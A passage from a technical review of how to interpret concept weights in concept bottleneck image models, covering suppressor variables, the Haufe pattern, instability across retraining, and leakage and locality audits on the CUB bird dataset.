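The suppressor can also have the largest weight. If the lighting score had a standard deviation of 0.25, its weight would be −3.2. Wilming and colleagues mention cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature. Standardising the weights helps here, since it brings lighting back to 0.8 in absolute size, compared with 1.41 for redness, but it doesn't help in general. If the model has three colour concepts, for the head, breast and wing, and each score is the sum of the species signal, the lighting and some independent noise, the model has to subtract the lighting once for each colour. The best weights are therefore proportional to (1,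 1, 1, −3). If the signal, lighting and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised weights are 1.73 for each colour and −3 for lighting, so lighting again has the largest weight in absolute size.

Suppressors are likely in image models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in image classification. It also gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a nonzero weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A clinician who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more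 common in one sex. Both papers add that sparse weights do not prevent this problem, since dropping a suppressor can make the model less accurate.

Contributions don't expose the problem either. In the photograph of the brown bird at sunset, lighting contributes −1.2, which is larger in magnitude than redness's contribution of 1. Wilming and colleagues find that integrated gradients, permutation importance and several other common scores also give the suppressor a nonzero value. (Their formula for integrated gradients wrongly contains squared scores, but the correct value is also nonzero.) Deletion tests don't help, because removing lighting lowers the accuracy from 95% to 84%, so an importance score that ranks lighting highly will look faithful.

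### The Haufe pattern

The best-known remedy comes from brain imaging, where researchers predict a mental state or a disease from measurements at many locations and then want to know which locations are involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a function originates, so a location that only helps the model cancel noise would be the wrong one to choose.

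Their method multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. For concepts, the result is

pattern = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the concept scores and w is the list of concept weights for one class. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one concept score and the logit. In the bird example, using the covariances within a species, the entries are:

- redness: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36
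- lighting: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0

Lighting gets zero because the model has subtracted its effect, so the logit doesn't change with the light. If we use the covariance over all photographs, the difference between the species raises the variance of redness to 2, and the pattern becomes (1.36, 0). The original formula also divides by the variance of the output, which gives (1, 0) in both cases. This matches the example's setup, in which the species moves redness by 1 in either direction and doesn't move lighting.

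The pattern also stays the same however the weight is divided between the duplicate concepts. If their shared score has a variance of 1, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (10, −8) all give the pattern (2, 2). The equal values make sense if we want to know how strongly each concept is associated with the model's prediction, since the two scores are the same.

Two problems from the previous section remain. The entries of the pattern depend on the scale of the concept scores, so entries for different concepts aren't comparable. Dividing each entry by the standard deviations of the concept and the logit turns it into a correlation, which is 0.82 for redness and 0 for lighting. In a softmax model, the pattern for a single logit is also as arbitrary as the weights behind it, so calculating the pattern for the difference between two logits is safer.

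### What the pattern leaves out

The model does use the lighting score. If that score rises by 1 and redness stays the same, the logit falls by 0.8, as the weight indicates. If the lighting detector broke, the predictions would get worse. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish between features that influence the model's decision and features that are statistically related to the class. Lighting belongs only to the first group, so its weight correctly describes the model's computation, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about birds.

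This reply is correct, but "using" a concept is ambiguous. Suppose someone retakes the same photograph under a warmer lamp. The lighting score rises by 1 and the redness score by 0.8 on average, so the logit stays the same. Editing the lighting score alone changes the prediction, but changing the actual light doesn't. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make a similar point about a model whose output is independent of a feature with a large weight. They apply it to hiring models, where an auditor can't tell from the weight on a protected attribute such as sex whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from other features.

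The Haufe pattern has the opposite weakness. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* that it depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. The pattern is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, so two models with the same outputs have the same pattern, even if they use different features.

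To demonstrate this, Mauri and colleagues trained linear models to predict people's ages from 2,600 brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They restricted one model to a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and another to one hemisphere. Both still predicted age well, with average errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their patterns looked very similar and covered large areas where every weight was zero, so they would have misled anyone relying on them to find which brain areas either model used.

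With the duplicate concepts, for example, a model with the weights (2, 0) does not use the underparts score, but both concepts have a value of 2 in the pattern.

In a penalised model, the pattern can even give a high value to a concept that has zero weight and no connection with the class. Suppose a sparse final layer drops the lighting concept and keeps redness, with weights of (1, 0). The logit is then just the redness score, which still contains the effect of the light. The pattern within a species is (1, 0.8), so lighting gets a high value even though it doesn't differ between the species. If the penalty only shrank the lighting weight from −0.8 to −0.5, lighting would get 0.3. Lighting got zero in the original example because the model had the best possible weights, and the penalties that produce sparse layers move the weights away from those values. This matters for concept bottleneck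 models because many have sparse final layers.

The weight and the pattern are therefore best read together. In the unpenalised model, lighting has a weight of −0.8 and a pattern of 0, which is typical of a suppressor. A duplicate that the lasso has dropped has a weight of 0 and a high pattern. A dropped suppressor gives the same combination, but comparing the concept directly with the class labels tells the two cases apart. None of this works well in borderline cases. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a real suppressor may carry a little information about the class, which makes its correct importance unclear.

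### Patterns for non-linear models

The formula above needs a linear layer, but some concept-based models have a non-linear final stage, such as the small network that Koh and colleagues used to grade knees. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to such models with a method called PatternLocal. It explains one prediction at a time:

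1. Fit a simple linear model that imitates the network around the input in question. An existing method such as LIME does this by altering the input in many ways and recording how the output changes.
2. Take the training examples and give more weight to those that are close to the input.
3. Calculate the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output over these weighted examples, then divide by the variance of that output. A small constant in the denominator keeps the result stable.

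Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model multiplies (x₁ − x₃) by (x₂ + x₃), which recovers s₁s₂. Near any input, the slopes of this product are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for x₃, so LIME and similar methods usually give the distractor some importance. But the distractor's covariance with the local linear model's output is the variance of d times (s₂ − s₁ + s₁ − s₂), which is zero.

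This result holds only if the neighbourhood around the input is wide enough to contain the correlation that the method is meant to correct for. Gjølbye and colleagues present it for any round neighbourhood, but they use the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small round neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and have equal spread, so multiplying by their covariance hardly changes the slopes, and the distractor appears important again. Widening the neighbourhood, however, makes the linear imitation less accurate.

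PatternLocal did well on a benchmark of 40,000 artificial images, in which the class depends on Tetris-like shapes against a noisy background. In half of the scenarios the noise is smooth, so background pixels can act as suppressors. In most of the non-linear scenarios, PatternLocal's importance maps matched the true shapes much better than those of every other method. The exception was the scenario with smooth noise and shapes that move and rotate. There it still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model at all, did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the sharp outlines of the shapes, and the filters failed in their examples of brain scans with artificial lesions.

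They also tuned every method's settings against the true shapes on separate validation images. People who explain a real model don't have the right answers to tune against, so they may get worse results. The method also needs enough training examples near each input, and a feature has to mean the same thing in every example. Concept scores meet that last requirement better than pixels do, but the tests covered only pixels, image regions and compressed versions of the images.

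### How correlated are real concepts?

These calculations take the concept scores as given, but correlated training labels can also affect the scores themselves. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) studies this in CUB, the dataset of bird photographs, and in GTSRB, a set of 50,000 images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

In CUB, the most strongly correlated pairs of concepts are mostly the same colour on neighbouring body parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly. Heidemann and colleagues compared 5,095 pairs and found that 119 had a correlation of 0.6 or more, while 4,011 had one between −0.2 and 0.2. Strong correlations are thus uncommon, but 119 pairs are a lot for a model with 112 concepts. A concept can also be predictable from several others together without being strongly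 correlated with any one of them.

The correlation between concepts is even stronger in the traffic sign dataset. Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts, such as colours, shapes and symbols, and assigned them to each kind of sign. Only stop signs are octagonal and only stop signs have the word "stop", so these two concepts have identical labels. A dataset that people use therefore contains duplicate concepts like those described at the start of this section.

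One test of what a model learns from correlated labels compared its accuracy on two groups of test images for each pair of concepts. In "dependent" images both concepts are present or both are absent, and in "independent" images only one is present. A model that recognises each concept separately should do equally well on both groups. On CUB, accuracy on the independent images fell as the correlation rose, while strongly negative correlations reduced accuracy on the dependent images. Both results suggest that the model partly infers one concept from the other. The test understates the problem because perfectly correlated pairs have no independent images and are excluded. On GTSRB, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images of both kinds for the comparison.

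Heidemann and colleagues also edited a few images. After they removed a bird's bill, the model still predicted three concepts describing the bill with high confidence. It still predicted two of them with high confidence after they removed the whole head. On traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 1 barely changed the score for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both. The accuracy comparison had suggested the opposite, because "number 2" did worse on independent images, so correlations with other concepts are probably involved.

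A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Heidemann and colleagues generated images containing two to four 3D shapes and trained models on data in which one pair of shapes always appeared together. They then tested the models on images without this correlation:

| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy for each shape in the pair | Effect on other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% and 43.1% | Sphere falls to 82.3% |
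| Cube and cone | 45.1% and 99.8% | Cylinder falls to 80.7% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% and 78.4% | All others stay above 97% |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% and 77.5% | All others stay above 99% |

In the first two rows, the model learned the shape that was easier to recognise and used it as a stand-in for the other. In the last two, it learned neither properly. Weaker correlations did less damage. With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) dropped only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, but with less data it dropped at lower correlations. Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because the test images normally have the same correlations as the training images.

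Heidemann and colleagues trained only the part of the model that produces concept scores, so they have no results on concept weights, but we can infer the effect on them. If a model uses the presence of a torus to detect icospheres, its scores for the two shapes will be nearly equal even on images that contain only one of them. The scores are then more strongly correlated than the labels, and the final layer is closer to the case where only the sum of the weights matters. The weight on "icosphere" would also mostly describe the effect of a torus. The Haufe pattern can't correct this, because it uses the same scores.

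Training a separate model for each concept removed most of the damage to the other shapes, but it didn't reliably help the correlated pair. Giving more weight to the independent images during training worked better. It raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% when the correlation between the torus and the icosphere was 0.94, and from 93.4% to 97.0% when it was 0.88. This method needs some images that contain only one of the two concepts. There are none for the octagon and the word "stop", so someone would have to collect or generate images of octagons without the word.

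## Do the weights stay the same when the model is retrained?

Training the same kind of model again with a different random seed, list of concepts or set of images usually produces one that is about as accurate but has different weights. A hospital that uses a particular skin-lesion model can still read that model's weights exactly. But a claim such as "blue whitish veils are the most important sign of malignancy" goes beyond that model, and it is hard to defend if the next training run ranks a different concept first.

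Some differences between runs are harmless, such as a new scale for a concept's scores or a constant added to its weights for every class. Comparing weights from different runs therefore requires first centring them over the classes and standardising them.

### A new list of concepts

In an early example, Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concept list for their label-free method a second time and repeated the whole procedure, because the concepts come from GPT-3, whose output can vary for the same prompt. The new list had 4,380 concepts, compared with 4,523 before. (The paper's main text gives 4,505 for the original model.) Accuracy was 71.89% with the new list. With the old list, it averaged 71.95% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points.

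The explanations changed much more than the accuracy. In two randomly chosen images shown by Oikarinen and colleagues, the main concepts behind each decision differ between the two models. On one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" matter in both models, but their contributions differ. All the concepts still look relevant. Two images can't show how large the effect is in general, and the researchers don't measure how well the two models' concept rankings agree.

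Part of this change is unavoidable, because a weight measures what a concept adds to the other concepts in the model. With Oikarinen and colleagues' usual filters, the largest weights for "automobile" in a CIFAR-10 model are on the concepts of four wheels and a steering wheel. Without the filters, the top three concepts are "cars", "car" and "a car". The two models have accuracies of 86.26% and 86.56%.

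When the final layer is trained on fixed concept scores, it adds almost no randomness because its training problem has a single best solution. A new seed can therefore change the weights only by changing the scores. In a jointly trained bottleneck model, the scores and weights are learned together, so a new seed can change both.

### Equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect" in 2001 after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is at most ε above that of a good reference model. These models can reach similar accuracy by different reasoning.

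Feng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, search this set for ten models that differ as much as possible:

1. Take a pretrained image network and freeze it.
2. Give each of the ten models its own small trainable corrections to the network's layers, its own linear concept predictor and its own final linear layer.
3. Train all ten together to minimise (largest class loss) + λ × (largest concept loss) − α × (diversity). Diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the models' concept scores for the same image.
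4. Check which models belong to the Rashomon set, using separate validation images.

The first two terms use the worst of the ten models, so no model can become inaccurate for the sake of diversity. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, this method used 7.6% of the memory that ten separate models needed. Most of the saving comes from processing the models one at a time within each training step, and the rest from training only small corrections to a shared network. But training took 176 passes through the data instead of 34.

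For the check in step 4, the loss is the class error rate plus the concept error rate, and ε is 0.03. Feng and colleagues describe this as a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points for each rate. But it applies to the sum, so a model could pass with a class error rate three points higher if its concept error rate didn't increase. All ten models passed on AwA2, CIFAR-10 and CUB. On AwA2 and CIFAR-10, where the paper plots the two accuracies separately, the models predicted classes about as well as ordinary retrained models or better, and their concept accuracy was slightly lower.

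To compare the models' reasoning, Feng and colleagues took the ten most important concepts from each model and counted the different concepts across all the models. Ten models with the same top ten concepts would give a count of 10.

| Dataset | Models trained to differ | Ordinary models with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 59 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 61 | 36 |
| CUB (birds) | 63 | 51 |
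| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 57 | 36 |

AwA2 has 85 concepts, and ten lists of ten drawn at random would contain about 61 different ones. The models trained to differ therefore agree on their top concepts hardly more than chance would predict. This shows how much freedom the data leave, but the training objective rewarded the disagreement. The last column is a better guide to what a developer would see after changing the seed. Those models agree more than chance, but far from perfectly. (The counts include only models within the tolerance, so some may cover fewer than ten models.)

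Feng and colleagues based these rankings on SHAP, an attribution method, rather than on raw weights. In a linear layer, the usual version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the distance of the concept's score from its mean, so the rankings can differ even if the weights are the same. Concept accuracy in these models depends only on whether a score is above or below zero. Suppose one model scores "stripes" at 8 and "paws" at 0.5 on a tiger, and another does the reverse. Both correctly detect both concepts, but their scores have a cosine similarity of only 0.12. The diversity term may partly reward this kind of difference in scale.

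The models also behave differently in a test on tigers. Feng and colleagues chose eight concepts, such as stripes and claws, and reversed the signs of five of their scores at a time. Reversing the same five scores had no effect on some models' accuracy, while others lost up to 99.5%. Differences in scale may explain part of this too, since reversing a score of 8 changes it by 16 and reversing a score of 0.5 changes it by 1.

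The paper's charts of individual classes need to be read carefully. One model's main concepts for "beaver" include "fly", "stripes" and "desert", while another's include "chewteeth" and "small". The colour key describes an absent concept with a positive weight as "excluding evidence" that supports the class, but by the paper's formula such a concept lowers the logit. An absent concept supports the class when its weight is negative, which the key labels "spurious".

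### Which part of the randomness matters?

A random seed usually controls several sources of randomness at once. To separate them, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained four groups of 100 networks. Only the initial weights varied in the first group, only the order of the training data in the second, and only dropout, which switches off random units during training, in the third. All three varied in the fourth. For pairs of models that made the same prediction for an input, they then measured what share of the models' most important input features coincided.

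On three datasets of numerical measurements, changing the initial weights generally altered the explanations and predictions more than changing the data order or dropout did. Someone who varies only the data order could therefore underestimate how much the explanations would change in a full retraining.

The image results count against the claim that explanations are always unstable. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the source of randomness made less difference. The overlap between explanations also hardly changed when Apicella and colleagues widened the accuracy tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so admitting more models didn't bring in more disagreement. They call this agreement stable, but the word refers to the flat trend. It doesn't mean that any two models had nearly the same explanation. Predictions still varied, and on CIFAR-10 at least two models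 in the set disagreed on up to about half of the test images. (With as many as 100 models, a single dissenter is enough.)

Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks learn similar features in every run and vary mainly in the final classifier. They present this as a hypothesis, since their image and numerical tests used different network types and can't isolate the cause. If it is right, concept weights could change between runs, because they are in the final classifier. Pixel-based explanations, which this study compared, could stay similar even then.

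### The images used to fit the concepts

An explanation can change even if nobody retrains the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) took one trained network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and explained it using two probe datasets, which are sets of concept-labelled images used to fit explanations. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. For each dataset, they fitted a sparse linear model that predicts the network's output from the true concept labels, and ranked the concepts by coefficient.

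| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Ramaswamy and colleagues list ten randomly chosen scenes. The two explanations share one top concept for eight of them and none for the other two. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so the two datasets provide very different amounts of evidence about how dogs affect the network's output.

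The concept vectors also change. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts to the network's activations, once with each dataset. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This result is most relevant to post-hoc bottleneck models, which compute their concept scores from such vectors, although the study didn't test any. Two developers who collect different example images of "dog" could get different concept scores as well as different weights.

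Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They concede that this is difficult, because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Estimating the uncertainty

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should Be Uncertainty Aware* that much of the instability comes from treating noisy concept scores as exact. Their estimator, U-ACE, explains a trained network using concepts that the user describes in words.

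For each concept, U-ACE first looks for a direction in the network's activations that reproduces CLIP's scores for the phrase across the probe images. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, cos α, measures how well the network represents the concept. If CLIP gives one image a similarity of cos θ to the phrase, then

concept score = cos θ · cos α  and  error = sin θ · sin α

Suppose cos θ is 0.25. A well-represented concept with cos α = 0.95 gets a score of 0.24 and an error of 0.30. A poorly represented one with cos α = 0.5 gets a score of 0.13 and an error of 0.84.

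U-ACE then fits a linear model from the concept scores to the network's logit. The most probable weights are those that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·mᵢ)² + γ Σₖ εₖ²wₖ²

where yᵢ is the logit for image i, mᵢ is its list of concept scores, εₖ is the average error for concept k, and γ is fitted to the data. This is a ridge penalty that is larger for noisier concepts. If the two errors above were typical, the penalty on the poorly represented concept would be nearly eight times as large. The calculation is Bayesian, so it also gives a standard deviation for each weight, and U-ACE ranks concepts by the weight divided by this standard deviation.

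The intervals helped in a small experiment with a network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. Red and green should be equally important. When Piratla and colleagues removed all the red images from the probe dataset, most methods gave red the wrong importance. U-ACE gave it a wide interval, so the difference between red and green wasn't statistically significant. U-ACE was also better at ignoring irrelevant concepts, such as names of fruit, that the researchers added to the list.

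The main test used a scene classifier, about 730 concepts and the same two probe datasets that Ramaswamy and colleagues compared. Piratla and colleagues converted each concept's rank to a number between 0 and 1 and measured how much it changed between the two datasets. The average change was 0.19 for U-ACE, or about 140 places. It was 0.32 and 0.33 for adaptations of two bottleneck methods, and 0.41 for both TCAV and a sparse linear model fitted to the true labels. Two unrelated rankings would differ by 0.33 on average over all concepts, so each older method's rankings agreed little, if at all, between the datasets.

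Stability alone proves little, since a method that scored every concept zero would be perfectly stable. Piratla and colleagues therefore also compared each method's rankings with those of the linear model fitted to the true labels, and U-ACE's were the closest. But that linear model was one of the two least stable methods when the dataset changed. The intervals also don't account for CLIP's mistakes about a concept, as Piratla and colleagues acknowledge, or for the changes that would follow from retraining the network.

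### What to report with the weights

A report of concept weights should include results from several seeds, with everything else held fixed, and state which sources of randomness varied. Ten runs are enough to reveal severe instability but not to measure it precisely. If a concept is in the top ten in seven of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 40% to 89%. Repeating the analysis with a second concept list or probe dataset tests whether the weights depend on that choice, which changing the seed can't show.

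Each weight should be reported with an interval, but its average across runs can mislead when two concepts are nearly identical. Suppose a sparse model puts a weight of 2 on "yellow belly" in half the runs and on "yellow underparts" in the other half. Both weights average 1, a value that no run produced. Apicella and colleagues suggest also reporting how often each feature is among the most important ones, which would reveal that the weight switches between the two concepts.

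Rank agreement can be measured by a rank correlation or by the average overlap between two runs' top concepts, and it should be reported with the value expected by chance. Two random top-ten lists share 1.2 concepts on average if the model has 85 concepts, but 8.3 if it has 12.

Developers who train many models can also choose the one whose weights look most sensible. Feng and colleagues warn about this cherry-picking and suggest setting the selection criteria in advance or reporting the other models alongside the chosen one.

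## Does a concept score measure the concept it is named after?

A concept's contribution can be calculated correctly and still mislead if its score tracks something else in the image. In the songbird example, "yellow belly" has a weight of 2 and a score of 0.4, so it adds 0.8 to the logit. Suppose the network gets that score from the bird's head, because every species in the training data with that kind of head has a yellow belly. Setting the score to zero would still lower the logit by 0.8, but covering the belly in the photograph would change nothing, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model recognised the bird by its belly. Standardised weights and the Haufe pattern can't be used to detect this mistake, because both are calculated from the same scores.

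### Leakage and bypasses

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition of leakage. Let C be the true label of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the class. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a "yellow belly" score leaks if it is more informative about the species than a correct yes-or-no answer about the belly would be. Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept in place of Y, as when the "yellow belly" score also reveals the colour of the wings.

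Fractional scores make leakage easy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from its scores for only two concepts, "3" and "4". If the scores were correct yes-or-no answers, the model could classify 3s and 4s but would have to guess on the other eight digits, so it would be right 60% of the time if all digits were equally common. With fractional scores, a 7 and an 8 get slightly different scores for "3" and "4", and the final layer can use these differences to do better. The weight on "3" then partly reflects digits that aren't 3s.

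In an example of leakage from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". To measure leakage, the paper sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the class and compares how well the learned scores and the true concept labels predict the class. The measure is zero if the learned scores never predict the class better than the true labels do.

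Class information can also bypass the concept scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector and predicts the class from these vectors, but its users see only one score per concept. The hybrid models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues also have a bypass, so the weights on their named concepts explain only part of the logit. If class information leaks into the scores instead, the weights can account for the whole logit, but the concept names misdescribe what the scores measure.

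### How much can the CUB labels explain?

In October 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* examined both problems on the standard dataset of bird photographs, starting with the labels. In the original dataset, one online worker labelled each photograph, but most later work uses Koh and colleagues' majority vote for each species.

The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises to 84% when only the labels the workers were most certain of are kept, so hesitant workers aren't the main reason for the disagreement. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. This can happen when the sexes have different plumage and most of the photographs are of one sex. In the rest, the species label marks a concept that the worker didn't see, often because the bird's pose hides it. Some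 of the workers' labels are also wrong, including labels for bodies and tails in photographs that show only a head.

These figures make high concept accuracy look suspicious. A model that reported only what is visible in each photograph would match the species labels about 82% of the time. The standard bottleneck model and the concept embedding model in the audit both matched about 95% of the species labels, but their accuracy fell to 81% when the auditors tested them against the workers' labels. A model that recognises the species can get every species-level concept right from the species alone, without any evidence from the relevant body part.

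The auditors then trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' true labels for each photograph. The best of them, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, whereas reported accuracies for common concept-based models are 70% or more. A model could exceed 37.5% using the concepts alone, because the labels are noisy and a concept score can vary with how yellow a belly is, while the label is only yes or no. But models trained on the same per-image labels reached 58% (the standard bottleneck model) and 68% (the concept embedding model), so much of their accuracy needs another explanation.

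To look for bypasses, the auditors trained a new linear classifier on each model's concept scores and compared its accuracy with the model's own:

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding model, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Standard bottleneck model, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% |
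| Standard bottleneck model, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% |

The concept embedding model clearly uses information that its scores don't contain. A linear classifier trained on its internal vectors, instead of its scores, recovered nearly all of its accuracy under both kinds of labels, so the missing information is in those vectors. The smaller gaps for the standard bottleneck model are weaker evidence, because that model is designed to predict only from its scores. The auditors acknowledge that its gap may come from differences in how the two classifiers were trained.

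### Where does the extra information come from?

A standard bottleneck model doesn't need a bypass because its concept scores already contain much information about the species. The auditors traced this information by changing one part of a model at a time. In every version, a linear classifier predicted the species from the final concept scores alone, so no information could bypass them.

The size of the image region each feature depends on made the most difference. The auditors replaced ResNet50, whose features can draw on most of a 224-pixel-wide photograph, with versions of BagNet, whose features each use only one small patch.

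| Region behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the small region that a concept like "orange beak" refers to. But some of the drop comes from losing real concept information, because a very small patch can't show the shape of a wing. BagNet also differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size, which may contribute to the drop.

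The auditors point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 43% comes from a model trained on species labels. The same model reached 25% when trained on per-image labels, well below what those labels support.

Joint training had the opposite effect. When the auditors trained the 33-pixel model to predict species and concepts together, the accuracy of predicting species from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Training on species had moved the scores away from the concepts and towards whatever separated the classes.

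### The head as a stand-in for the body

Small patches have another advantage, which is that one can trace each score to the exact patch that produced it. The auditors checked whether that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part:

| Part the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
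| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When concept labels were assigned by species, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so anything that identifies the species predicts all of them, and heads identify bird species well. Labeling each image separately weakened this shortcut, but the model still didn't use the tail or legs. The test covered only concepts that were present and that the model had detected, so missed concepts don't explain the model's failures.

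The "yellow belly" score may be correct on almost every photograph in the dataset even if the model computes it from the bird's head, unlike a score that responds to the wrong property everywhere. The weight on the "yellow belly" score is then a reasonable guide to which species tend to have yellow bellies, but a poor guide to what the model would do with an unusual bird.

### Hiding the evidence

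In a blunter test, the auditors blurred the body part that each concept describes to see whether the score fell, then compared the result with that of blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

| | 33-pixel model (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall when the right part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Excess over blurring a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
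| Excess over blurring an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species predictions that change | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The different scales don't explain the contrast, since halving the first column's falls would still leave them several times larger. Blurring a part changed almost a fifth of the concept embedding model's predictions while its concept scores hardly moved, so inspecting those scores would not reveal why a prediction had changed. The 33-pixel model's scores responded much more, but mostly to blurring the head. Its scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the auditors blurred the head, whereas its scores for other parts fell by only 0.135 when they blurred those parts.

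The audit's findings agree with those of an earlier study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a concept predictor is local if it uses only the part of the image needed to recognise the concept. On CUB, blacking out the relevant part changed a standard model's concept scores by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. For a label-free model, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. In one photograph, the model's prediction for tail colour stayed the same after the tail was removed. Heidemann and colleagues found the same when they edited out birds' bills.

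Correlated concepts probably explain much of this. Raman and colleagues also made artificial images in which each position contains a square or a triangle, independently of the other positions. On these images, a standard model responded to masking as it should, with a change of 0.500 for the relevant shape and 0.052 for an unrelated one. But the concept embedding model responded almost equally to both (0.380 and 0.355), so making the concepts independent doesn't always solve the problem.

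Even the standard model failed a harsher test on these images. Raman and colleagues searched for the changes outside a shape's position that would most alter its score. In a seven-layer network with perfect concept accuracy, these changes could move the score across the whole range from 0 to 1. Such deliberately chosen pixel patterns wouldn't occur in ordinary photographs, but they show that a network's scores can still depend on the rest of the image even when it predicts independent concepts with perfect accuracy. Early stopping, penalties on large parameters and training on altered images didn't fix the problem without lowering accuracy.

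Raman and colleagues also prove that a model can predict a concept accurately without any direct evidence for it. Suppose there are s clues from other concepts, each of which appears in at least a fraction β of images and predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. A predictor that uses only these clues can have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

If the clues are independent, the second term is the chance that no clue appears. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is about 8%. A predictor could then reach a concept accuracy of 92% without ever using the part of the image that shows the concept.

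Hiding the parts of an image relevant to a concept can even raise that concept's score. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) illustrates this with one photograph of a hummingbird, in which several of the affected scores rose. Two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong, yet the model still named the species correctly. The paper also compares how three models organise the internal features that support each concept. The models' concept accuracies on CUB were within a percentage point of one another, but a score for how cleanly the features divide by concept ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. That score comes from a single training run per model and, as Huang and colleagues say, doesn't establish that the features respond to the right visual evidence.

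### The length of the feature vector

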